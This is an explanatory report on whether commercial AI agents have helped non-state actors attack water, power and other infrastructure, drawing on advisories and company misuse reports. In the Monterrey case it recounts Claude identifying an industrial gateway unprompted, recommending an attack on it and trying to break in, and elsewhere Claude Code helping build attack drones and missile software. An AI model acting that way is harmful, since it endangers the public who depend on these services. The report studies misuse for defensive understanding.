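# Commercial AI agents, non-state actors and attacks on critical infrastructure

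## What are AI agents, non-state actors and critical infrastructure?

Commercial AI agents are products that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies sell them, mostly to people who want software written, documents handled or computer systems looked after. An agent that can write code and run commands on its owner's machines might also help someone break into other people's machines, including those that run pumps, substations and pipelines. Critical infrastructure means the services that depend on such equipment, such as power, water, transport, fuel and health care. US law defines it as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health and safety. Governments have worried for decades that hostile states would attack these services. With agents on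 general sale, the worry extends to non-state actors, meaning people and groups that no government directs, such as criminal gangs, political hackers, terrorists and individuals acting alone.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot and an agent can contain the same model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals independently over time, using outside tools, with only limited or intermittent human oversight.

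Most of the difference lies in the software around the model, called the harness. Suppose a programmer at a water utility asks an agent to find out why some customers received two bills in March. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a browser. The model first outputs an instruction to open a certain file. The harness opens it and sends the contents back to the model. The model then outputs an instruction to search the billing database, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. This loop continues for minutes or hours, until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit and stops. The harness also stores standing instructions, as well as notes that help the model keep track of a long task. Depending on its settings, it either waits for the programmer's approval before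 each risky step or proceeds without it.

No one has to check the intermediate steps, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. In a 2025 experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A repeat some months later, with newer models and a second agent as supervisor, went much better in Anthropic's offices but badly at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the system lost over $1,000. Agents have improved a great deal since, but they still combine a model, tools, a loop and a harness in the same way.

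### How people obtain an agent

The harness often runs on the user's own computer while the model runs on a company's servers. Every turn of the loop then sends a request to those servers, and whoever operates them can in principle inspect it. How much the model's developer learns about the user depends on how the user got access.

| Route | How it works | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
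| Subscription | A person pays a monthly fee and uses the developer's own app or coding tool | The account, the payment details and the requests |
| API (a connection for programs) | The customer's software sends requests with an API key, a secret code that charges the use to the key's owner | The key's owner and the requests; usually not the people who use a product that the owner has built |
| Cloud platform | A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft offers the model to its own customers | Whatever the contract provides, which may be very little; the cloud company knows the customer |
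| Reseller | A firm buys access and sells it on, often alongside other models | The reseller's account and the requests, but not the reseller's customers unless it passes on their details |
| Download | Anyone can fetch the files of an open-weight model and run them on their own or rented machines | Nothing after the download |

The table describes what a developer can see, but the developer does not always look at or keep all of it. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer does not retain their requests. Even when the developer can read every request, the name on the account may be false, and it can be hard to tell from the text whether the network an agent is working on belongs to the user.

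### The office and the pumps

Infrastructure companies use two kinds of computer systems. Office information technology (IT) handles email, payroll, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, and says it is used in every kind of critical infrastructure.

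Maroochy Shire, a coastal district in Queensland, Australia, is a good example because a court case left an unusually full public description of its sewerage system. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reports that in 2000 the system served about 120,000 people and treated an average of 35 million litres a day through 880 kilometres of sewers. At each of its 142 pumping stations, a small computer started and stopped the pumps on instructions from a control centre and sent alarms back. In many plants, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment directly, does this work. All of this equipment is OT. A utility of this kind also has office systems, whose failure means late bills or unpaid staff, whereas an OT failure can release sewage into a creek.

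An intruder who has got into a utility's billing system does not yet control its pumps. In a well-run utility, the office and control networks meet at only a few guarded points. The control equipment uses different software, which an intruder used to office computers may never have seen. Operators also watch the process and can run much of it by hand. How well utilities maintain these protections varies a lot. CISA and FBI's *DarkSide Ransomware* (2021), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its federal police, urged owners to separate the two networks and test manual controls regularly, which suggests that not all of them did. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Security of Water Infrastructure Control Systems* describes how Australian water companies once kept control systems isolated, then connected them for remote monitoring and control. The Queensland Audit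 Office, the auditor in Maroochy's state, observed that organisations commonly secure their financial systems but do not always do the same for the computers that run their plant. Some utilities have left control devices reachable from the public internet, so an intruder can reach them without going through the office network.

To do lasting damage through a control device, an attacker generally has to understand the process nearly as well as the people who run it. The effect of changing a setting depends on the particular plant, including how large the tanks are, how fast they fill, which alarms respond, and what mechanical protection works independently of the computer. Much of this knowledge is local, and some of it is known only to the staff and not written down. A stranger who changes a value may achieve nothing, set off an alarm, or stop a pump that somebody restarts by hand ten minutes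 later.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Criminals want money. The DarkSide group, whose software hit the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, supplied "affiliates" with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and took a share of the proceeds. According to CISA and the FBI, the group had publicly said that it preferred to target organisations that could afford large ransoms rather than hospitals, schools and charities. Such gangs can pay for specialists and have plenty of practice attacking office networks. They do not aim to cause physical disruption, which may hurry a victim into paying but also attracts government attention that harms their business.

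Hacktivists, who break into computers for a political cause, want publicity. In a December 2025 advisory on pro-Russia hacktivists, the FBI, CISA, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and partner agencies judged that these groups mainly seek notoriety. Their methods are cheap and easy to copy. One group, Z-Pentest, largely avoids the usual tactic of flooding websites with traffic and instead claims intrusions into industrial equipment, because those get more press. Hacktivists therefore have an interest in causing physical disruption, or at least in appearing to.

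None of the main incidents before AI agents was the work of a terrorist group as most people would understand the term, although terrorists aim to harm people and so would seem to have the strongest reason of anyone to attack a water supply. How much technical skill such a group could muster is largely guesswork. The Queensland Audit Office lists terrorism among the possible threats to water control systems, along with curious individuals with technical ability and trusted insiders with a grudge. Lone individuals are even harder to generalise about than terrorist groups. They may act from curiosity, conviction or resentment, and they usually have only their own time and knowledge, though an insider's knowledge can be considerable.

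A state proxy presents itself as one of these independent actors while a government supports or directs it. It can have the resources of an intelligence service, and its willingness to cause physical disruption depends on its sponsor's policy. Proxies are hard to tell from independent groups, as the December 2025 advisory shows. The FBI, CISA and NSA assessed that a unit of Russian military intelligence had probably supported the creation of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn in 2022 and had probably paid for some of its tools. They described NoName057(16) as the covert project of a centre set up on behalf of the Kremlin, and said that Sector16, a novice group, "may have received indirect support". Z-Pentest formed in September 2024, when administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, unhappy with the money they were getting from military intelligence, started a separate group with an administrator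 of NoName057(16). If the agencies are right, some of the same people were working in a state-backed group in the summer and a separate one by the autumn, using the same methods.

This uncertainty is useful to the sponsor. A 2026 study by the security company KELA, reported by The Jerusalem Post, treated plausible deniability as a main concern because most state-financed hacktivist groups have no clear link to the state that pays them. Evidence about funding tends to reach only intelligence services, often years late, and public accounts then qualify it with words such as "likely" and "may". Any count of attacks by non-state actors therefore depends on how the person counting classifies groups that may have state backing.

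### The record before AI agents

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Judging uplift requires a baseline of attacks carried out without AI, and the public record of these is fairly short.

Vitek Boden, the Maroochy attacker, had supervised the installation of the sewerage control system for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month. Over the next few months, pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and technicians had to go out and operate stations by hand. In March 2000, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars dealing with the consequences and the contractor spent more than 500,000, according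 to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The number of faults did not return to normal until October, six months after Boden's arrest.

The case has been retold so often that some accounts contain errors. Abrams and Weiss first attribute Boden's arrest to a chance traffic stop, but in their fuller account, which follows the court's, he was already under surveillance. Although they also write that his appeal was rejected, the case history at Queensland Judgments shows that in May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of his thirty convictions and left his two-year sentence in place.

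Colonial Pipeline is the best-known criminal case. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. Blount, the company's chief executive, told Congress that staff then shut down the pipeline themselves to keep the malware from spreading to the control network, and that all 5,500 miles of it were at a standstill about fifteen minutes after the shutdown began. The pipeline had about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. CISA and the FBI reported no indication that the attackers had reached the control network. Fortune (2021) reported that by Monday 10 May the company was reopening the line in segments and aimed to restore most of the service by the end of the week. Separate networks may therefore keep an intruder away from the pumps without keeping the service running, because a company that is unsure how far the intruder has got may stop the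 pumps itself.

Three months earlier, a much smaller incident had made headlines around the world. In February 2021, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021) announced an unlawful intrusion at a plant in Florida. Somebody had apparently raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,000. An operator reversed the change at once. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that alarms would otherwise have alerted staff in time, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021). Officials cited the case for years as proof of the danger. Two years later, CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported the FBI's statement that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Braithwaite,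 by then out of office, had called the incident a "non-event" and attributed it to an employee at the keyboard. The sheriff's case was still open, so a real attack remains possible, but Oldsmar is poor evidence of what outsiders can do.

In late 2023, hackers attacked American water controllers. A persona called CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, and FBI, CISA and NSA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) linked it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A December 2024 update reported at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater. The attackers stopped the devices from working as intended and replaced their displays with a message against Israel. They had also claimed other attacks, in Israel, that never took place. The attackers are hard to classify because the Revolutionary Guard is an armed force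 of the Iranian state, the United States and Canada list it as a terrorist organisation, and its hackers posed as activists. Such attacks have since become more serious. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a group with ties to Iran has been disrupting controllers in American water, energy and local government since at least March 2026, causing financial losses and interrupting operations in a few cases.

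The pro-Russian groups caused less disruption than they claimed. Victims told the FBI, CISA and NSA that the most common effect was that operators temporarily couldn't monitor the process. Victims then had to run it by hand and sometimes pay a specialist to restore the controller. Some attacks caused physical damage. Nobody had been injured by the time of the advisory, although the groups had attacked factories and community facilities with people inside.

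### What limited the damage

Lack of skill held back the hacktivists most visibly. According to the FBI, CISA and NSA, they used basic methods that worked only against poorly protected equipment, and they chose victims that were easy to reach. A dairy farm or a small waterworks was as likely a target as a strategically important site, and probably more likely, since larger operators tend to be better defended.

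Labour is easier to overlook. Despite his expertise, Boden drove out at least 46 times in eight weeks, according to Abrams and Weiss. Even a state-linked campaign reached only about 75 known devices in about three months. Each target takes hours of a competent person's time, and a small group has few such hours. The hacktivists seem to have saved time on preparation. They often looked up whose equipment they had entered only afterwards, and frequently named the wrong victim.

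Maroochy differs from nearly everything else on the list because the attacker understood the process. Witnesses at the trial said that whoever was responsible knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to. The pro-Russian groups often misunderstood the processes they were trying to disrupt and could not predict what their changes would do. Their ignorance kept the harm down on average, but a person who cannot foresee the effect of an action can also do more harm than intended. Attackers' ignorance is also less of a protection against states. In the 2026 campaign, FBI, CISA and NSA found changes that allowed equipment to enter unsafe conditions without any warning to the operators, which suggests a better grasp of how the plants worked.

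An attacker's intent also matters, separately from its ability. DarkSide's affiliates had the skill to halt a major fuel company's operations, but the group responded with something close to an apology. In a statement quoted by Fortune, it said its aim was "to make money, and not creating problems for society", and it promised to vet its affiliates' targets in future. A ransomware gang has good reason to say this when the US government is looking for it, but the statement is consistent with how such gangs make money. The most skilled non-state attackers have therefore generally had little wish to cause physical harm, and the hacktivists who wanted to cause it mostly did not know how.

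## Have commercial AI agents been used against critical infrastructure?

An attacker used a commercial AI agent inside a Mexican water utility in January 2026 but did not reach the pumps. Attacks in summer 2026 stopped pumps in the United States and put a British power plant out of service, but investigators suspect Iran, and nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent was used. News coverage has often conflated these events. It helps to distinguish them by asking whether the attacker was a non-state actor, whether the attacker used a commercial agent, and whether the attack affected a physical process.

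### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into several Mexican government organisations and took large amounts of government data and civilian records. Researchers at the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February and published their findings in April. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May, is the main account of the intrusion at the utility.

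Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI models. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write and revise the tools, and do most of the technical work. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

An attacker got into a water utility's office network in January and used Claude to survey it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker did not ask Claude to look for operational technology (OT). Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and the office network. It correctly identified the gateway, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. Claude then researched the product and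 made two rounds of automated attempts to get in, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control systems or could see what the plant was doing.

Claude was working as an agent here, since it explored a network, tested its own tools and corrected them when they failed. But the attacker kept close control of it. Dragos describes the exchanges as prompt and response, so the attacker was giving instructions throughout.

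Dragos judged that current AI models gave attackers no new capability specific to industrial systems. The methods in the Monterrey files were familiar and publicly available. Dragos also had not seen, in any of its investigations, the autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure that some commentators feared. But it found that Claude had saved the attacker a great deal of time. Tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop took hours. Claude also identified the gateway within hours of getting access to the office network, while a person mapping the network by hand would usually need considerably longer.

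For a utility, the discovery of the gateway matters more than the speed. Criminals who are good at attacking office networks have generally known little about industrial equipment. This attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of it or earlier interest in it, but Claude supplied the knowledge without being asked. An intruder who breaks into a water company for its customer records may now learn which server leads towards the pumps without looking for it. However, recognising a gateway takes far less skill than running a waterworks, and because the attempt failed, the case does not show what Claude could have done on the other side.

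It is also hard to tell how much of this the attacker would have managed alone, because the files record what Claude did but not what the attacker would have noticed in another week of looking around. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising utilities that preventive measures are no longer enough without monitoring. Its factual findings deserve more trust than this advice because they rest on scripts and records from the intrusion, which outsiders seldom see.

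The attacker remains unidentified. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and SecurityWeek reports no link to any known state or criminal organisation, only that the attacker consistently used Spanish. The attacker's lack of interest in OT would fit a criminal or a lone individual, but intelligence services also steal government records in bulk, so the case can't count as a confirmed non-state attack.

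### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and Environmental Protection Agency issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A). The agencies warned that unidentified actors were using AI to write scripts for attacking a common family of industrial controllers in the United States. The actors were looking for poorly protected devices, reading data from them and writing data to them. The sectors they targeted most were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

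The agencies judged that the actors were probably studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. They called the threat active rather than theoretical, and said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools. They did not report any plant stoppages or damage to equipment.

The advisory is the strongest official statement so far that attackers are using AI against industrial equipment, but it omits much of the information needed to judge the role of commercial agents. The agencies named no attacker, victim or AI product, and they did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. The scripts could have come from a coding agent, a chatbot whose output a person copied, or an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. Public evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations.

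Siemens, which makes the controllers, told the trade magazine Smart Industry that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities, only new techniques for exploiting devices that their owners had set up or run insecurely. A spokesman confirmed that "new techniques" referred at least partly to AI-generated code, according to the magazine's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The agencies' own description largely supports Siemens's account, since they also wrote of known weaknesses and public information, though the company has an obvious reason to point to its customers' settings.

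This also fits what Dragos found in Monterrey. AI can make an attack cheaper and quicker to prepare without making a new kind of attack possible, and the agencies and Dragos differ mainly in which of those facts they emphasise. How much the savings matter depends on what was holding attackers back. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, thinks time has replaced expertise as the barrier. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), he called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would be cheap. He is probably right about crude disruption, but an attacker who wants a particular result still needs to understand the individual plant, and the advisory contains no evidence that AI had provided that understanding.

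### The attacks on American water systems

The most disruptive attacks of the year began about three weeks before the advisory. On 26 and 27 July, hackers interfered with the controls of water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. In the small town of Braham, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump was not working, which threatened the water supply to homes (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). At least one city temporarily lost the use of a well and a treatment plant (Volz and Londoño, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026).

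Reports soon came in from other states, at least seven according to the FBI and later 12 or more according to Greig. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, compiled the incidents from press reports and expert analysis. It counted 36 in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, the next highest number. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduced these figures. At the end of August, CISA gave the first federal count, saying that hackers had targeted more than 100 water and wastewater systems in July alone.

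People noticed the effects, but most were brief. The hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin (2026) in the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reported that most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual operation, and that the water remained safe. SC Media UK's *Iran-linked hackers target UK power plant and US water infrastructure* also reports flooding at wastewater plants, but it took this from another news site, and the accounts from Minnesota do not mention flooding.

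Within days, US investigators preliminarily concluded that Iran, then at war with the United States, was probably responsible. Officials told Volz and Londoño that they had not settled the matter and that someone might be posing as Iranian to raise tensions, although former intelligence officials thought such a deception unlikely. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Fortune (2026) that researchers would be right to treat the attacks as Iranian "until proven otherwise". *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) quotes President Trump blaming Minnesota and its governor instead. In late August the federal agencies had still not formally attributed the campaign, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026).

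The security company Tenable said that the pattern matched CyberAv3ngers, the persona that US agencies had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard after the 2023 attacks on American water controllers. Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026) calls it a "faux hacktivist" group. On 30 November, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more detailed research. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) attributes to the group a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy systems in the United States and Britain. Unit 42 classes the group as state-backed. If that is correct, these attackers only presented themselves as a non-state group.

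The evidence that AI was used in the water attacks is much weaker than the coverage suggests. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA did not tie the AI-written scripts to any water system or to Iran. A connection is plausible, because Sabin reported that the type of controller in the August advisory had also played a key part in the water attacks, and Greig wrote that the advisory seemed to extend the campaign beyond water. But these controllers are used throughout American industry, so different attackers could easily choose them independently. Several security executives in Sabin's article explained how AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need, but they were talking about attackers in general and did not identify a utility where AI had made the difference.

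The scale of the campaign is not good evidence of AI either. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 American devices over about three months, whereas the 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 water systems in a single month, according to CISA. Counts of compromised devices and targeted systems are not strictly comparable, but the pace does seem to have risen. An AI agent could explain the increase, but so could ordinary preparation. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's research, describes 18 months of preparation, none of it attributed to AI, in which the group accumulated rented servers and learned to handle one manufacturer's equipment after another.

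Iranian hackers do seem interested in AI, however. OpenAI said in October 2024 that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT in planning attacks on industrial systems, according to Fixed Intel. They used it as a chatbot to help with research. On 20 November 2026 IntelFusions published a briefing headlined "Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow". AI may therefore have played some part in the summer's attacks too, but that would be use by a state.

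### The British power plant

On 22 August The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a power plant in Britain, which was then out of action for four days. The break-in happened at about the time the attacks on American water systems began. The plant was small, and its loss did not affect the wider electricity supply. Its operator has remained anonymous for security reasons, and the attack was reported to the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, according to SC Media UK.

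Very little else is public. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that outsiders did not know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. It is also unclear who shut the plant down. SC Media UK writes that the hackers did, while Sabin writes that the break-in prompted a shutdown, so the staff may have done it themselves, as at Colonial Pipeline. A shutdown by the hackers would be more worrying than a precautionary one by staff because it would mean the hackers could stop a generator at will, even though customers might not notice any difference.

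Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted energy systems in Britain, which is consistent with Mueller's assessment but does not confirm it. The only reference to AI in the coverage is a general remark that it makes such attacks easier.

Investigators have since implicated the group in another attack with physical effects. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that in October 2026 hackers tampered with the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets to try to spoil the food. The suspected attacker is again state-backed, and the article does not mention AI.

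### Does any case meet all three conditions?

The nearest candidate is a breach of an energy company, after which the criminals claimed that they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The incident has had hardly any attention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse that the company had found and stopped since December 2025, describes it in one sentence. The criminals were among several clusters that Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. These clusters used Claude heavily, and in one large theft AI agents did nearly all of the work.

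Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim. It does not say that the claim was true or that they changed the current on any charger, and extortionists have strong reasons to exaggerate what they can do to a victim. Still, the attackers were almost certainly non-state and used a commercial model largely as an agent, so this case is a closer fit than Monterrey.

| Case | Non-state attacker? | Commercial agent? | Physical process affected? |
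|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Unknown | Yes, under a person's direction | No |
| Scripts in advisory AA26-231A, August 2026 | Unknown | AI of an unknown kind | None reported |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Probably not; Iran suspected | Not shown | Yes: pumps, pressure, some plants offline |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Probably not; Iran suspected | Not shown | Yes: out of service for four days |
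| Energy company with home car chargers, 2026 | Yes, criminals | Yes, probably | Claimed, not confirmed |

No public case meets all three conditions. The attacks that stopped equipment appear to have come from a state-backed group with years of practice and long preparation. The people who clearly used agents wanted data, and in Monterrey the attacker gave up on the control systems after the first attempts failed. Before AI agents, too, the most capable criminals had little interest in physical disruption.

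The entries "not shown" and "unknown" do not rule out the use of AI, which is hard to detect from the victim's side. A town that finds its pump switched off can restore it and perhaps trace the connection, but it will rarely learn whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's script. The evidence from Monterrey exists because researchers obtained the attacker's files, and the evidence on the energy company exists because Anthropic could inspect the use of its own service. No one has published anything comparable for the water attacks or the power plant, so an agent may have helped in either without the public record showing it.

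Dragos published its judgement that AI added no new industrial capability in May, and the Monterrey intrusion took place the winter before, with the models of that time. Anthropic says that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in its September report involved its most capable classes of model. Attackers' use of agents has meanwhile spread. IntelFusions reported on 30 November that, according to CISA, AI attack agents were speeding up intrusions in the United States. Dragos' judgement still describes the known cases well, including those in the August advisory, but it covers past attacks and does not establish a limit on what agents can do.

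### Sabotage that does not go through a network

People can also damage infrastructure physically, for instance by setting fire to a cable or attacking a substation. There is no well-documented public case of an AI agent helping a non-state group do this. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's September report, whose section on conventional weapons covers six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None of them is about sabotaging power, water or transport. Two involve groups that may count as non-state, and both groups used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build things rather than just ask for information.

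One was a small team in Russia that set out to build a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic thinks they were probably freelancers who mixed civilian and military work rather than a state body, although they claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state institutions. Claude Code wrote and tested software and saved it directly into the team's project files, and the team loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. The drones were meant to choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. The team used a location in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, for its demonstrations, so the project is part of the war there rather than covert sabotage.

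The Yemeni case came closer to actual use. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and on missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic does not say whom the cell worked for. The Houthis, an armed movement that governs territory without wide international recognition, control most of northern Yemen, so "non-state" would be a loose description even if the cell was theirs.

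These cases indicate that agents, as opposed to chatbots, have very probably done practical work for armed or would-be armed groups outside a regular state weapons programme. It is doubtful how far this carries over to sabotage. According to Anthropic, the groups already had the hardware and the relevant expertise, and Claude took over the programming. A guided rocket needs a lot of programming, whereas most sabotage of cables, pipes and substations has needed none. Anthropic can also fully see only what happened on its own service. It banned the accounts in Yemen, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude.

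## How much do AI agents add to what a small group can do?

AI agents save attackers a lot of labour, so one person can now break into more organisations, and do it faster, than before. It is less clear how much agents help a small group get deep into a well-defended network, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a non-state group using one to control a physical process.

### Speed, scale and depth

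Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. Speed is how long an attack takes, such as the hours between entering a network and copying its data. Scale is how many victims the same people can attack in a given period. Depth is how far the attackers get into each victim's systems and how much they control when they stop. Depth matters most in attacks on a water or power company, because its office network is usually several steps away from its pumps or generators.

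Measuring any of these requires a figure with AI and one without. If a criminal using Claude empties a database in three hours, investigators can only guess how long the same criminal would have needed alone. A randomised trial provides both figures because it randomly assigns some participants to use AI and others to work without it. However, volunteers attacking a practice network may behave differently from criminals attacking a real one.

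### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic in June 2026, examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to match the users' activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, so the study covers only well-documented misuse.

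The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how serious the actual or possible effects were. They added these parts together because Anthropic wanted the score to pick out people who had built working malware but not yet used it. Traditional risk formulas multiply the parts, which would give such a person a zero. Multiplying suits predictions of whether an attack will succeed, since one missing ingredient makes it fail. A high score on Anthropic's scale means a case is worrying, and the researchers warn that it does not predict success.

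The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers carry out more advanced operations, but they say part of the rise may be due to Anthropic getting better at detecting serious misuse. The mix of activity did shift in the direction they describe, as users used Claude more often to look up accounts inside networks they had already entered (up 8.9%) and less often for phishing (down 8.6%).

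Still, most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832, 560 used it to write malware, whereas only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network. The low figure is relevant to infrastructure because an intruder has to move through the network to get from a utility's billing system to its control equipment. The 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though part of that gap may exist because such activity has some of the highest weights in the scoring.

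About 80% of the users misused the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers found no statistical difference between their scores and those of people who only used the chat window. An agent may add less than its reputation suggests, but more likely the score is a poor measure of how much people finished, because it is based largely on what they were trying to do.

The most quoted result in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is the weak link between skill and risk. The researchers removed technical skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Squaring that figure shows that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled users also employed almost as many techniques as the most skilled, about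 16 on average compared with 20.

The correlation shows that a user's skill is a poor guide to how worrying their use of Claude is, but it can't show whether beginners succeed as often as experts. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that skill has stopped mattering. One part of the score measures how much Claude contributed, so an expert who needs little help can score low on that part, while a beginner who hands everything over to Claude scores high. The experts most able to hide what they were doing are also probably missing from the data.

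### What individuals and small groups have done

The September report covers fewer cases in more detail, and Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, are the clearest example of speed. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third operation, attackers broke into a company that provides online software and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

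The criminals stole valuable data, including more than a terabyte from one technology provider that contained millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Only one of their reported results, the unconfirmed claim about home car chargers, concerns a physical process.

The other main case is about scale. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The operation ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist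 then built a dark web search service where anyone could look up, by name, people linked to the targeted movement.

Both cases come from one company, Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models and only the misuse it detects. It also has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful and its investigators as effective. Amazon's similar finding, reached by a different route, is therefore useful. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, that used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker compromised more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Amazon could see how the attacker worked because plans and victims' data had been left unprotected on a public server.

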